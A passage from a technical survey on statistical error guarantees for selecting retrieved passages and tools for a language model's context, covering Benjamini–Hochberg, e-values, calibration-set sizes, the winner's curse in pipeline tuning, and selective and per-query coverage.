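Other tests are less robust. An engineer might first want to test whether a pool contains anything relevant at all, and a standard way to do so is Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues show that when the pool is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 20% of the time.

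In context selection, the theorem's harder condition to meet is that the irrelevant candidates must be independent of each other. Passages retrieved for one query usually aren't, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. The dependence is often positive, which BH may well tolerate, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Some scoring methods create negative dependence instead. For example, if a ranking model's scores must sum to 1, a higher score for one candidate leaves less for the others.

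The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure avoids the question because it is valid under any dependence, provided that each p-value is valid. It runs BH at the lower level

$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m}.$$

The divisor is 2.93 for ten candidates and 7.49 for 1,000. In the example, the procedure admits nothing at level 0.2. Admitting even the first three passages would require a level of about 0.29.

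E-values offer a less costly way to handle dependence. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence that the candidate is relevant. The e-BH procedure sorts the candidates from the largest e-value to the smallest and admits the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number with

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{qk}.$$

If the procedure admits $R$ candidates, each has an e-value of at least $m/(qR)$. Each irrelevant candidate $j$ among them adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion, and $1/R$ is at most $q e_j/m$. The expected value of $e_j$ is at most 1 for each of the $m_0$ irrelevant candidates, so the expected false discovery proportion is at most $q\,m_0/m$. The proof only adds expected values, so the bound holds under any dependence between candidates.

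Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, build on e-values that compare a candidate with the average calibration item. (They use them to let a user choose the error level after seeing the results.) A simple version fixes a cutoff $t$ in advance. Every candidate that scores below $t$ gets an e-value of 0, and every other candidate gets

$$e_j = \frac{n+1}{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge t\}}.$$

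In the example, five of the 99 calibration passages reach a cutoff of 0.79, so the top four candidates each have an e-value of 100/6, or 16.7. At level 0.2, admitting four requires e-values of at least 10/(0.2 × 4) = 12.5, so e-BH admits the same four passages as BH. However, this version depends on guessing a good cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.60, six candidates have an e-value of 5.9, but admitting six requires at least 8.3, so e-BH admits nothing.

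Each e-value must still be valid for its own candidate, and pooling many passages from a few calibration queries could make it invalid. Drawing one irrelevant passage at random from each calibration query avoids this problem, as it does for coverage. If the queries are exchangeable, a randomly chosen irrelevant passage from the new query is exchangeable with those draws. The e-BH bound then holds regardless of how passages within a query depend on each other. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) develops e-values for grouped data more generally.

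None of these results accounts for deliberate manipulation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that changing even one score can sometimes break BH's control of the false discovery rate.

### How many labelled items it takes

The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$. To admit a single candidate on its own, BH needs a p-value of at most $q/m$, which is possible only if

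$$n \ge \frac{m}{q} - 1.$$

The requirement is the same for e-BH with the e-values above, because they can't exceed $n+1$ and admitting only one candidate requires an e-value of at least $m/q$. Jin and Candès encountered this limit when they compared their method with a Bonferroni correction, which tests every molecule at level $q/m$. They had to reduce the test set to 1,000 molecules because their calibration set couldn't produce small enough p-values for a larger one.

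| Candidates | Level $q$ | Irrelevant calibration items, BH or e-BH | Same, Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 49 | 146 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99 | 292 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 499 | 2,249 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 1,279 | 6,954 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9,999 | 74,854 |

Calibration sets of these sizes are feasible, since most search results are irrelevant and a language model can label them. But if each item has to come from a different query, 499 items require 499 labelled queries.

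A larger calibration set also doesn't make the test easier to pass. To be admitted alone from 50 candidates at level 0.1, a passage has to score in the top 0.2% of irrelevant passages. In a registry of 128 tools, the size Kher and colleagues used, the one right tool would have to outscore all but about one in 1,280 irrelevant tools, and few relevance scores separate relevant items from near-misses that well.

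The p-value limit is looser when several candidates pass together. If four of ten candidates have equally small p-values, BH can admit all four at level 0.1 with only 24 calibration items. FDR control is therefore hardest on queries that depend on one piece of evidence, where missing it also does the most harm.

The sizes in the table are all for a marginal guarantee. For one particular calibration set, the chance that an irrelevant item gets a p-value of 0.1 or less can differ from 10%. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of this chance across calibration sets. With 100 calibration items, it exceeds 15% for roughly one set in twenty.

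Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that they are valid for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration items and $\delta = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. With this adjustment, admitting a single passage from 50 candidates at level 0.1 takes about 2,300 calibration items instead of 499.

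### Using the share of relevant items

Since BH's real bound is $q\,m_0/m$, it is stricter than it needs to be when many candidates are relevant. Storey's correction estimates the irrelevant share from the p-values themselves. Relevant candidates rarely have large p-values, so the method counts those above some value $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

It then runs BH at level $q/\hat\pi_0$. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values under the same independence condition.

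But the estimate is unreliable when the pool is small. In the example, only one p-value is above 0.5, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimated share of irrelevant passages is 2/5, but the true share is 6/10. Running BH at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 admits nine passages, five of them irrelevant.

Conformal selection, the method Jin and Candès propose, learns the share from the calibration set instead. Its calibration items are a random sample of labelled candidates, both relevant and irrelevant. For yes-or-no labels and the score they recommend, the p-value is

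$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{irrelevant calibration items scoring at least } s_j\}}{N+1},$$

where $N$ counts all the calibration items. BH then makes the selection. The method also works for numerical outcomes, such as selecting molecules whose binding strength is above a threshold.

Adding 66 relevant passages to the 99 irrelevant ones in the example gives $N = 165$ and multiplies every p-value by about 0.6. At level 0.2, BH now admits all four relevant passages and two irrelevant ones, a false share of 1/3. At level 0.1, it admits three relevant passages and one irrelevant one, a false share of 1/4.

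For these smaller p-values, Jin and Candès guarantee only that the chance of a candidate being irrelevant and also having $p_j \le u$ is at most $u$. Among irrelevant candidates alone, the chance that $p_j \le u$ can exceed $u$. In one of their examples, more than 9% of such candidates have a p-value of at most 0.05. These p-values still allow control of the false discovery rate if all the calibration items and candidates are independent draws from one source, or under a somewhat weaker exchangeability condition.

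The extra admissions depend on new pools having the same mix of relevant and irrelevant candidates as the calibration set. If 60% of calibration items were irrelevant but 95% of candidates for a new kind of query are, the bound weakens from 0.2 to about 0.32. P-values computed from irrelevant items alone don't have this problem, so they seem the better choice for a system whose queries vary widely in how much evidence exists.

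### One cutoff, tested on held-out data

BH sets a new cutoff for every pool. A team can instead choose one cutoff in advance and use labelled data to bound the error rate among the items that pass it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this approach to a language model that judges whether another model's answers are correct.

The judge gives each verdict an uncertainty score, and the system accepts verdicts that score below a threshold. On labelled examples, the team counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for counts of independent yes-or-no events, converts these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a limit of 10.2% at 95% confidence. If a verdict is too uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again with a second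 threshold. It abstains if the new verdict is also too uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues call the error rate among accepted verdicts the false discovery rate, but it differs from the quantity BH controls. Their limit is a high-probability guarantee rather than a marginal one. It also pools all accepted items, while BH's rate averages the false share over pools. If a system admits one irrelevant passage for each of nine queries and 91 relevant passages for a tenth, the pooled error rate is 9%, but the average false share is 90%.

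Unlike BH, this method doesn't need more labels for a larger pool. If 29 accepted examples contain no errors, they are enough to certify an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence. But the calculation requires independent examples, so applying it to passages would mean using about one passage per query.

The tests covered 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The average error rate stayed at or below its limit for every combination of judge, answering model and benchmark. However, the system accepted few verdicts under strict limits. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model and a 5% limit, it accepted 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other three benchmarks. With a 20% limit, it accepted between 74% and 100%. Much of that was due to web search, which raised the accepted share on Natural Questions from 7%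 to 82%.

The formal guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed beforehand. In the main experiments, Badshah and colleagues instead picked the best pair using the calibration data. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

### From generated claims to retrieved documents

The most direct use of BH in a retrieval system so far is *CiteGuard*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its null hypothesis is that a claim is unsupported. After the model writes an answer, CiteGuard converts a score for each claim and its evidence into a p-value and applies BH or Benjamini–Yekutieli. It keeps the claims that pass, with their citations, and abstains on the others.

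On FEVER and Natural Questions, the share of unsupported claims fell from 28–31% to below 10% at $\alpha = 0.10$, and CiteGuard kept 86–92% of the supported claims. If 30 of 100 claims were unsupported, CiteGuard would keep about 62 of the 70 supported claims and at most 6 or 7 of the unsupported ones. These are strong results, but CiteGuard filters the claims a model writes rather than the passages it reads. By then, the model has already processed any misleading passage, and an agent may already have acted on it. A retrieved passage can also fully support a claim and still be wrong.

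No published work seems to test BH on the passages, tool descriptions or tool outputs that enter a model's context. The closest method for retrieved documents is C3R, from Manoharan (2026), *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*. For each subject area, it bounds the average share of the top ten results that come from the wrong area, such as nutrition abstracts returned for a question about a scientific claim. The bound holds with high probability over calibration sets.

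Separate bounds matter because the share of wrong-area results varies widely between collections. Manoharan merged four public collections totaling 237,786 documents. Without any control, wrong-area results made up 63% of the top ten for SciFact queries and 56% for queries from NFCorpus, a nutrition collection, but about 1% for the other two.

C3R uses a small classifier to estimate the area of each query and document, then drops documents whose estimated area differs too much from the query's. A calibration step sets a threshold for each area. As in conformal risk control, C3R bounds the upper envelope of the share of admitted documents that are irrelevant.

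The classifier sometimes assigns a query to the wrong area, and the guarantee has to allow for that. Let $\bar\rho$ be an upper limit on how often it misassigns an area's queries, and $\bar\pi$ an upper limit on the share of queries assigned to the area that belong elsewhere. If calibration certifies a false share of $\alpha$ for the queries assigned to an area, the false share for the area's true queries is at most

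$$(1-\bar\rho)\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\bar\pi} + \bar\rho.$$

For NFCorpus, with $\bar\rho = 0.11$ and $\bar\pi = 0.15$, a final bound of 15% requires calibrating at about 4%. This was possible in 34% of 1,000 random calibration splits, and C3R returned nothing in the others. For SciFact, $\bar\rho$ was 0.23 and the target was 5%, so C3R always returned nothing. Manoharan reports that no split violated the bound on false results, but the splits where C3R returned nothing could not have violated it.

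Looser targets let C3R return documents, but it still misses much of the relevant evidence. On SciFact, with a 40% limit on the share of irrelevant documents, recall in the top ten was 0.12, compared with about 0.40 for a version that knew each query's true area. Results were best where few documents were irrelevant to begin with.

A document from another area may also be useful. Manoharan built a second test from four parts of the US federal regulations and had a language model classify 180 results from the wrong part. It classified 17% as citing the wrong authority, 29% as off-topic, and 54% as rules that legitimately apply across parts. A bound on wrong-area results would count these rules as errors too.

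BH can also be used to limit the opposite mistake, which is excluding acceptable items. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether outside suppliers' data is too different from a buyer's own. The null hypothesis is that a supplier is acceptable, and rejecting it excludes the supplier. The false discovery rate is then the average share of excluded suppliers that were acceptable, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many bad suppliers get through. Anyone adapting such a test to screen tool servers would need to check what its null hypothesis is.

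### Empty contexts and lost evidence

BH can meet its target by admitting nothing, as it does in the ten-passage example once the level drops below 0.1. At 0.09, the first three p-values slightly exceed their limits, so BH admits no passages instead of three, although the pool contains four relevant ones.

When a pool contains nothing relevant, the right result is an empty one. Admitting any item from such a pool makes the false share 1, so BH at level 0.1 admits something from at most 10% of these pools, whereas the largest-gap rule always admits something. An assistant that can search again or decline to answer could make good use of an empty result.

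As with accepted agent runs, a low average can hide a high failure rate. If a rule admits anything for only 20% of queries, an FDR of 10% allows half the items in those queries' contexts to be irrelevant on average.

Most importantly, the guarantee doesn't limit how much evidence is lost. Jin and Candès note that reversing the labels bounds the share of good candidates among those screened out, but this doesn't bound recall. If a pool of 100 passages contains five relevant ones and the rule discards everything, only 5% of the discarded passages are relevant, even though all the evidence is lost.

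A coverage guarantee can conflict with a bound on the share of irrelevant passages. In the example, the conformal filter set for 90% coverage admitted six passages, which included all the relevant evidence but also two irrelevant passages, and it lacked the BH guarantee. BH at level 0.1 kept that guarantee but admitted only three passages and missed half the relevant evidence. Only a score that ranks relevant passages further above irrelevant ones would make both targets easier to meet.

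Admitting the top passage whenever BH returns nothing can raise the false discovery rate by the probability that BH returns nothing and the top passage is irrelevant. If both happen for 15% of queries, the guaranteed limit rises from 10% to 25%.

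## What if the same data choose the rule and judge it?

Most guarantees so far assume that a team fixes its scoring model, admission rule and error level before looking at the calibration data. Learn Then Test is a partial exception, since it lets a team use the same data to pick among the thresholds it certifies. But engineers often try many scoring models, prompts and cutoffs on one labelled set, keep the best, and report its error on that same set. They may also make claims about items because those items ranked highest, or relax the error level after seeing how little a strict one admits. Each of these practices invalidates a different part of the proofs, so each needs a different remedy.

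### The winner's curse

Suppose a team compares 64 recipes on 100 labelled queries, where a recipe is a combination of retrieval rule, cutoff and prompt. Every recipe has a true error rate of 50%, but the measured rates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team keeps the recipe with the lowest measured rate, which is low only by luck. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on one query, $M$ the number of recipes and $k$ the number of queries, the winner looks better than it is by about

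$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log M}{k}},$$

according to Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 0.14, so the winner appears to have an error rate of 36%. (The formula is a little high for 64 recipes. If their errors are independent, the average is closer to 0.12.) Labelling four times as many queries halves this bias, known as the winner's curse.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated how the winner's curse affects confidence intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When all candidates were equally good, the winner's interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of simulations. When one candidate was far ahead, the figure was 88.8%, because the same candidate nearly always won and luck had little influence. The winner's reported error is therefore least reliable when the candidates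 are about equally good, which is also when it matters least which one is chosen.

### Fresh data or a wider margin

The simplest remedy is to choose the rule on one set of labelled queries and measure its error on another. This works for any choice, including one that an engineer made by eye and never wrote down. For a conformal filter, it means choosing the scoring model on one set and calibrating the cutoff on another. The drawback is that it requires extra labels.

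Simultaneous inference keeps all the data in use and instead widens the margin until it covers every option at once. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no recipe's true error exceeds its measured error by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

With 100 queries and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.122 for a single recipe fixed in advance and 0.189 for the best of 64 recipes. A team with 200 labelled queries could use half to choose among the 64 and half to evaluate the chosen recipe, for a margin of 0.122, or use all 200 for both, for a margin of 0.134. Splitting gives the narrower margin here, but the team is more likely to choose badly because it chooses on half the data. With fewer than 20 recipes, using all the data for both gives a narrower margin as well as more data for the choice.

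A simultaneous guarantee averages over which option wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one truly superior candidate and used the Bonferroni correction to cover all candidates at the 90% level. The winner's interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when an inferior candidate had won. A team could then have both a poor choice and a misleading interval. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional inference, which requires 90% coverage whichever option wins.

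The conditional method works out how the winner's score would vary among datasets in which it wins. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, this distribution is a bell curve with the part below the runner-up's score removed. The resulting interval is close to the ordinary one when the winner is clear, but extremely wide when there is a near tie, and its average width is infinite. Neighbouring cutoffs admit mostly the same passages and often nearly tie, so the method seems a poor fit for admission rules. It also needs a formal description of how the team chose the rule.

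Data carving is a compromise in which the analyst chooses the rule using part of the data, then computes the interval from all of it, conditional on that choice. It uses the labels more efficiently than splitting the data does, but little software exists for it.

Another approach limits how strongly the choice can depend on the data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) covers a system that uses a stable rule to pick one of several conformal methods, where $\eta$ and $\tau$ measure that dependence. To keep the miss rate after the choice at or below $\alpha$, each method must start with a miss rate of $(\alpha-\tau)e^{-\eta}$. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, that is 5.5%, so each filter must aim for 94.5% coverage instead of 90%.

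Reusing data sometimes makes a test more conservative. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picked the best of several models on a labelled panel and now wants to know whether an update improves it. If the team reuses that panel, the old model's lucky score makes the update look worse by comparison, so a false upgrade is less likely. The paper's test counts the items that only the update gets right, $b$, and those that only the old model gets right, $c$. It accepts the update if the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin is at most 5%.

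Chen and Li prove that the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting an update that is no improvement, whichever model won and even if the models tend to fail on the same items. The proof requires independent items, right-or-wrong scoring and an update recipe that doesn't depend on the panel. Because the old model's answers are already on file, 256 new model runs give 256 comparisons, whereas a fresh panel would give 128 from the same number of runs. However, neither of their two forward-looking studies showed that the test led to more accurate deployments than a fresh test with the same budget.

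### Pricing the choices in a pipeline

Building a real pipeline involves more than a single choice from a fixed list. An engineer may tune the retriever, filter the examples and edit the prompt, returning to the same labelled queries after each change. Li and Long calculate how much these choices can inflate the final score from a log they call a transcript. It records everything that depended on the scored data and affected the result, such as the winning recipe and the queries used to score it.

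Their proof compares the real pipeline with an imaginary one, in which the same transcript is paired with an independent copy of the data. In the imaginary pipeline, the reported error is an ordinary average over $k$ new examples, so it has no bias. The real pipeline can differ from it only to the extent that the transcript carries information about the data. Li and Long call this amount the selection capacity and measure it by the mutual information $I$. It is zero if the choices did not depend on the data and at most $\log M$ for one choice among $M$ options.

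Let the gap be the true error minus the reported error. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality of information theory gives, for every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\lambda\,E[\text{gap}] \le I + \frac{\lambda^2}{8k}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and taking the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\lambda = \sqrt{8kI}$, gives

$$E[\text{gap}] \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2k}}.$$

For 64 recipes and 100 queries, the average gap over many repetitions is again at most 0.14. For the one recipe a team deploys, Li and Long use a stricter measure of capacity, also at most $\log M$, and get the simultaneous margin given earlier. Their theory therefore adds little to the older correction for a single choice from a fixed menu, and is mainly useful for longer chains of choices.

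No general bound can be much smaller. Li and Long prove that for every $k \ge 16$ and every capacity $\kappa$ from 1 to $k/16$, some pipeline has an average gap of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\kappa/k}$. Their example is the winner's curse, with about $e^{\kappa}$ prompts that are each wrong half the time. When the capacity and the number of examples are both large, but the capacity is much smaller, the constant in the upper bound is also exact.

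Each successive choice adds to the penalty for reusing the data. Picking one of four instructions, then one of four retrieval rules, then one of four layouts adds $3\log 4 = \log 64$, or 4.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as one choice among 64. Reformatting the result without consulting the data adds nothing, and neither does testing on a fresh set.

If a team uses the same data to choose a shortlist and pick from it, the bound must account for both choices. Suppose the team uses its labelled queries to narrow 64 recipes to eight, then picks the best of the eight on the same queries. The correction for the final choice is $\log 8$. The correction for the shortlist $A$ is $\log(1/\Pi(A))$, where $\Pi(A)$ is the total probability of its recipes under a distribution fixed beforehand. If all 64 recipes have equal probability, this adds another $\log 8$, so the total is still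 $\log 64$. In a simulation where the shortlist contained only the winner, leaving out the shortlist correction reduced the coverage of a 95% bound to 57% with 64 candidates and to one trial in 4,000 with 1,024. Shortlisting passages for each new query needs no correction if the team fixed the retriever in advance, but tuning the retriever on the scored queries does.

$k$ is the number of examples used in the reported score, so a store of 10,000 labelled queries doesn't help if the score uses only 64 of them. Related examples count for less. A hundred equally weighted passages, ten from each of ten documents, count as only ten examples if passages from the same document can depend on each other in any way.

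If the pipeline may also choose which examples to report, it can score a mediocre prompt only on queries the prompt got right and report an error of zero. Li and Long show that a correction based only on the store size $n$, the number scored $k$ and the confidence level would have to be at least $1 - 2k/n$ to cover such cases. With 100 examples scored from a store of 10,000, that minimum is 0.98.

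### Choosing at random to pay less

Picking the single best recipe costs the full $\log M$ even when a dozen recipes are practically tied. Stability-constrained adaptive randomization (SCAR), Li and Long's alternative, draws a recipe at random for each new query. It starts from a distribution $\Pi$ fixed in advance, usually with equal weights, and multiplies each recipe's weight by $e^{-\lambda \times \text{measured error}}$. If $Q$ is the resulting distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

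$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average measured error} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8k}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ measures how far the weights have moved from their starting point. Putting all the weight on one of 64 recipes gives a divergence of 4.16 nats, while spreading it evenly over the best 16 gives $\log 4$, or 1.39. The team must fix $\lambda$ in advance, and Li and Long recommend $\sqrt{8k(\log M + \log(1/\delta))}$. With 64 recipes and 64 queries, $\lambda$ is about 60, so a recipe with an error rate five points above the best recipe's gets about a twentieth of the best recipe's weight.

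They tested this on Banking77, a collection of online-banking questions that a model must sort into 77 types. The 64 recipes were every combination of four instructions, four ways of retrieving worked examples and four layouts. The table shows the average upper limit on the true error at 95% confidence.

| Scored queries | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 64 | Qwen2.5-7B, SCAR | GPT-4.1-mini, best of 64 | GPT-4.1-mini, SCAR |
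|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.532 | 0.455 | 0.542 | 0.455 |
| 64 | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.326 | 0.296 |
| 256 | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.204 |

SCAR used between 0.86 and 1.78 nats. On held-out questions, its error rate was within 0.01 of the rate for the recipe with the lowest measured error, which a team would otherwise have deployed. The saving matters most when labels are scarce. Without worked examples, GPT-4.1-mini had an error rate of 28.2%. With 128 scored queries, SCAR's limit fell below that rate in 99.2% of draws, compared with 89.2% for the best of 64. With 64 queries, the shares were 40.9% and 5.4%. A team that adopts SCAR has to accept that identical queries may go through different recipes and that the limit applies to the mixture, not to any single recipe.

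Li and Long tested the bounds for picking a single winner in 24,000 selection trials, with 2 to 64 recipes and 16 to 256 scored queries. The gap never exceeded its 95% bound. The bound is probably too cautious, since it allows for failure in up to 5% of trials, and the typical gap was also far below it. With 64 recipes and 64 queries, the average gap was 0.023 for Qwen and 0.028 for GPT-4.1-mini, against a bound of 0.180. The recipes tended to fail on the same queries and differed widely in quality (from 9% to 37% error on Qwen), so luck had less effect than it would in the worst case. The trials also provide less evidence than 24,000 independent trials would, because they all resampled the same pool of 256 validation queries.

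The method certifies a pipeline's reported error, not the relevance of each passage it admits. A pipeline can meet a 29% limit on wrong answers even if every context contains an irrelevant passage, as long as the passage doesn't affect the model's answer. A team could instead certify average recall by defining the loss as the share of relevant passages missed, but that guarantee would still hold only on average over queries.

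### Claims about items that ranked highest

Selection also causes problems when the rule is fixed and only the items vary. Suppose a system gives each passage a conformal prediction set, which lists its plausible labels: "relevant", "irrelevant" or both. With 90% coverage, the set contains the true label for 90 of 100 passages on average. A set with both labels is never wrong, so if 60 passages have both labels and the other 40 have one, all ten errors are among the 40, an error rate of 25%. A system that admits only passages with the single label "relevant" draws from those 40. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) demonstrates this effect for two classes, where the error rate is acceptable over all examples but unacceptable among the selected ones.

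Selecting the highest-scoring items causes a similar bias. An item can rank near the top because it is good or because the model scored it too high. Coverage of 90% over all candidates therefore doesn't imply 90% coverage among the admitted ones. In the worst case, a rule that admits ten of 100 candidates admits exactly the ten whose prediction sets miss the true value.

The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected share of selected items whose sets miss the true value, counted as zero when the system selects nothing. Benjamini and Yekutieli, who introduced it in 2005, control it by raising each set's confidence level when fewer items are selected. To keep the rate at 10% when selecting five items out of 100, each set needs a confidence level of 99.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration examples with a conformal method. Their basic result assumes independent estimates. Requiring every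 set to be correct at once would also control the FCR, but *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that this is often stricter than necessary.

Like the false discovery rate, the FCR can be low simply because a system rarely selects anything. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, aim for a guarantee that rules this out. If $Y_j$ is the true label of candidate $j$ and $C_j$ its prediction set, they require

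$$P(Y_j \in C_j \mid j \text{ is selected}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method calibrates each selected candidate against a smaller reference set. A calibration item belongs to this set if the rule would still have selected the candidate's position had the two traded places. The method then applies the usual rank rule to this set alone. Given the selection, the candidate is equally likely to have any rank among these items, so the original coverage proof works again.

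For a top-k rule, the reference set is every calibration item that scores above the best rejected candidate. In the ten-passage example, a top-4 rule rejects the passage scoring 0.62, so the reference set contains the calibration items above 0.62. If 19 of 200 items qualify, a 90% prediction set uses the 18th smallest of their 19 nonconformity scores, which here measure how badly a label fits the prediction. If only eight qualify, the prediction set has to include every label. The guarantee therefore relies on a smaller effective calibration set and often gives less informative prediction sets.

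Jin and Ren tested the method on drug screening and intensive-care data. Among patients whose predicted range for length of stay was at most five days wide, ordinary conformal ranges missed the true length too often, and the new method met its target by widening them. In drug screening, ordinary sets contained the true value too rarely for the lowest-ranked molecules and more often than required for the highest-ranked ones. The pattern reversed with a different nonconformity score, so a team can't assume it knows whether selection will make coverage too low or too high.

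This is harder to apply to retrieval, because the proof needs a candidate to be exchangeable with the calibration items even given the other candidates. Molecules drawn at random satisfy this, but passages returned for one query generally don't, since their scores rise and fall together. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of irrelevant passages, because a set that lists both labels is always correct. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) reports only sets that meet a condition, such as being small enough, and controls the FCR among them.

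### Choosing the error level afterwards

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure admitted three of the ten passages at level 0.1 and four at level 0.2. An engineer who sees both results may well prefer the larger set and report a false discovery rate of at most 0.2, but BH's guarantee holds for a level fixed before the results are seen.

In an extreme case, none of the candidates is relevant and their p-values are independent. The engineer raises the level until BH admits something, then reports that level. Everything admitted is irrelevant, so the false discovery rate is 1. The reported level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages only 0.5.

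With e-values, the level can wait until after the results are in. Zhu and Simeone sort the $m$ candidates by e-value, from largest to smallest, and compute an estimate of the false discovery proportion for each possible cutoff:

$$\hat\alpha_k = \frac{m}{k\,e_{(k)}}.$$

If ten passages have e-values of 40, 25, 18, 16, 5, 4 and smaller values, the estimates for admitting the top one, two, and so on up to six are 0.25, 0.20, 0.19, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.42. The user can look at all of these estimates before deciding how many passages to admit. Someone who wants little irrelevant material would stop at four. Someone who must not miss evidence might take six and report 0.42.

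The proof covers all cutoffs at once. If $V$ of the top $k$ candidates are irrelevant, the false discovery proportion divided by its estimate is

$$\frac{V/k}{\hat\alpha_k} = \frac{V e_{(k)}}{m} \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{irrelevant}} e_j.$$

The inequality holds because every candidate in the top $k$ has an e-value of at least $e_{(k)}$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $k$, and its expected value is at most 1. However the user picks the cutoff, therefore,

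$$E\!\left[\frac{\text{false discovery proportion}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

Zhu and Simeone also cap the estimate at 1. This proof doesn't cover the cap. The inequality can fail if a system admits items when the estimate is 1, so the system should admit nothing in that case.

The guarantee limits only an average ratio, so the average estimate can still be lower than the false discovery rate. Suppose half of all pools have an estimate of 0.1 and no irrelevant items, and the other half have an estimate of 0.5 and only irrelevant items. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, which the guarantee allows. The false discovery rate is 50%, and the estimates average 30%. Zhu and Simeone state that the average estimate bounds the false discovery rate only approximately, and the approximation is good when the estimate varies little from pool to pool. They also prove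 that the estimate is reliable for individual pools once both the calibration set and the pool are very large, but that result doesn't cover a pool of ten passages.

This approach is useful only if the e-values are large. Zhu and Simeone divide a candidate's score by the average of that score and the calibration scores. If irrelevant passages score 0.45 on average, a perfect score of 1 gives an e-value of only about 2.2, and no estimate for a pool of ten can fall below 1 until at least five passages are admitted. A team would first have to spread out the scores, for example with an exponential function, and choose that function without looking at the calibration data.

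*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses e-values for answers that a language model has already written. Users can set the tolerated error after seeing the scores, and the method bounds "size distortion", a measure of error that accounts for this choice. In both cases, users are free to choose only the error level. Trying several scoring functions on the same calibration data and keeping the one with the largest e-values would bring back the winner's curse.

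## Does the guarantee hold for this query, with these labels, after the corpus has changed?

Even without an adversary, a team can choose its rule properly, on data it never reuses, and still fail a user. The guarantee may hold on average but not for that user's query, the calibration labels may be wrong, or the documents may have changed since calibration.

### Averages and single queries

Coverage can vary widely between queries even when it averages 90%. If every query has the same number of relevant passages, a filter can reach that average by keeping all of them for 80% of queries and half of them for the rest.

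A per-query guarantee of 90% would rule this out, but without assumptions about the data, only a nearly useless rule can provide one. Suppose a new query has one relevant passage among ten. No calibration example concerns this query, so the calibration data would look the same whichever passage was relevant. A rule with the guarantee must therefore admit each passage with probability at least 90%, or at least nine passages on average. A rule that ignored the scores and dropped each passage with probability 10% would give the same guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result in their textbook on conformal prediction. The exceptions are queries that recur often enough to have their own calibration examples.

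A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all queries. A filter with 99% overall coverage meets it, because even if all the misses fall within one tenth of the queries, the miss rate there is only 10%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method valid for every distribution can do essentially better than this crude approach of raising overall coverage. The requirement is difficult because "every group" includes groups that nobody could name in advance, such as the queries on which the filter happens to fail.

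### One cutoff per group

The task becomes feasible if a team names the groups beforehand, such as billing questions and technical questions. The team then splits the calibration queries by group and applies the rank rule within each, and the usual proof holds for each group separately. If the hard 20% of queries in the example formed one of these groups, their cutoff would drop until coverage reached 90%. The cutoff for the other queries could rise until their coverage fell from 100% to 90%, which would shorten their contexts.

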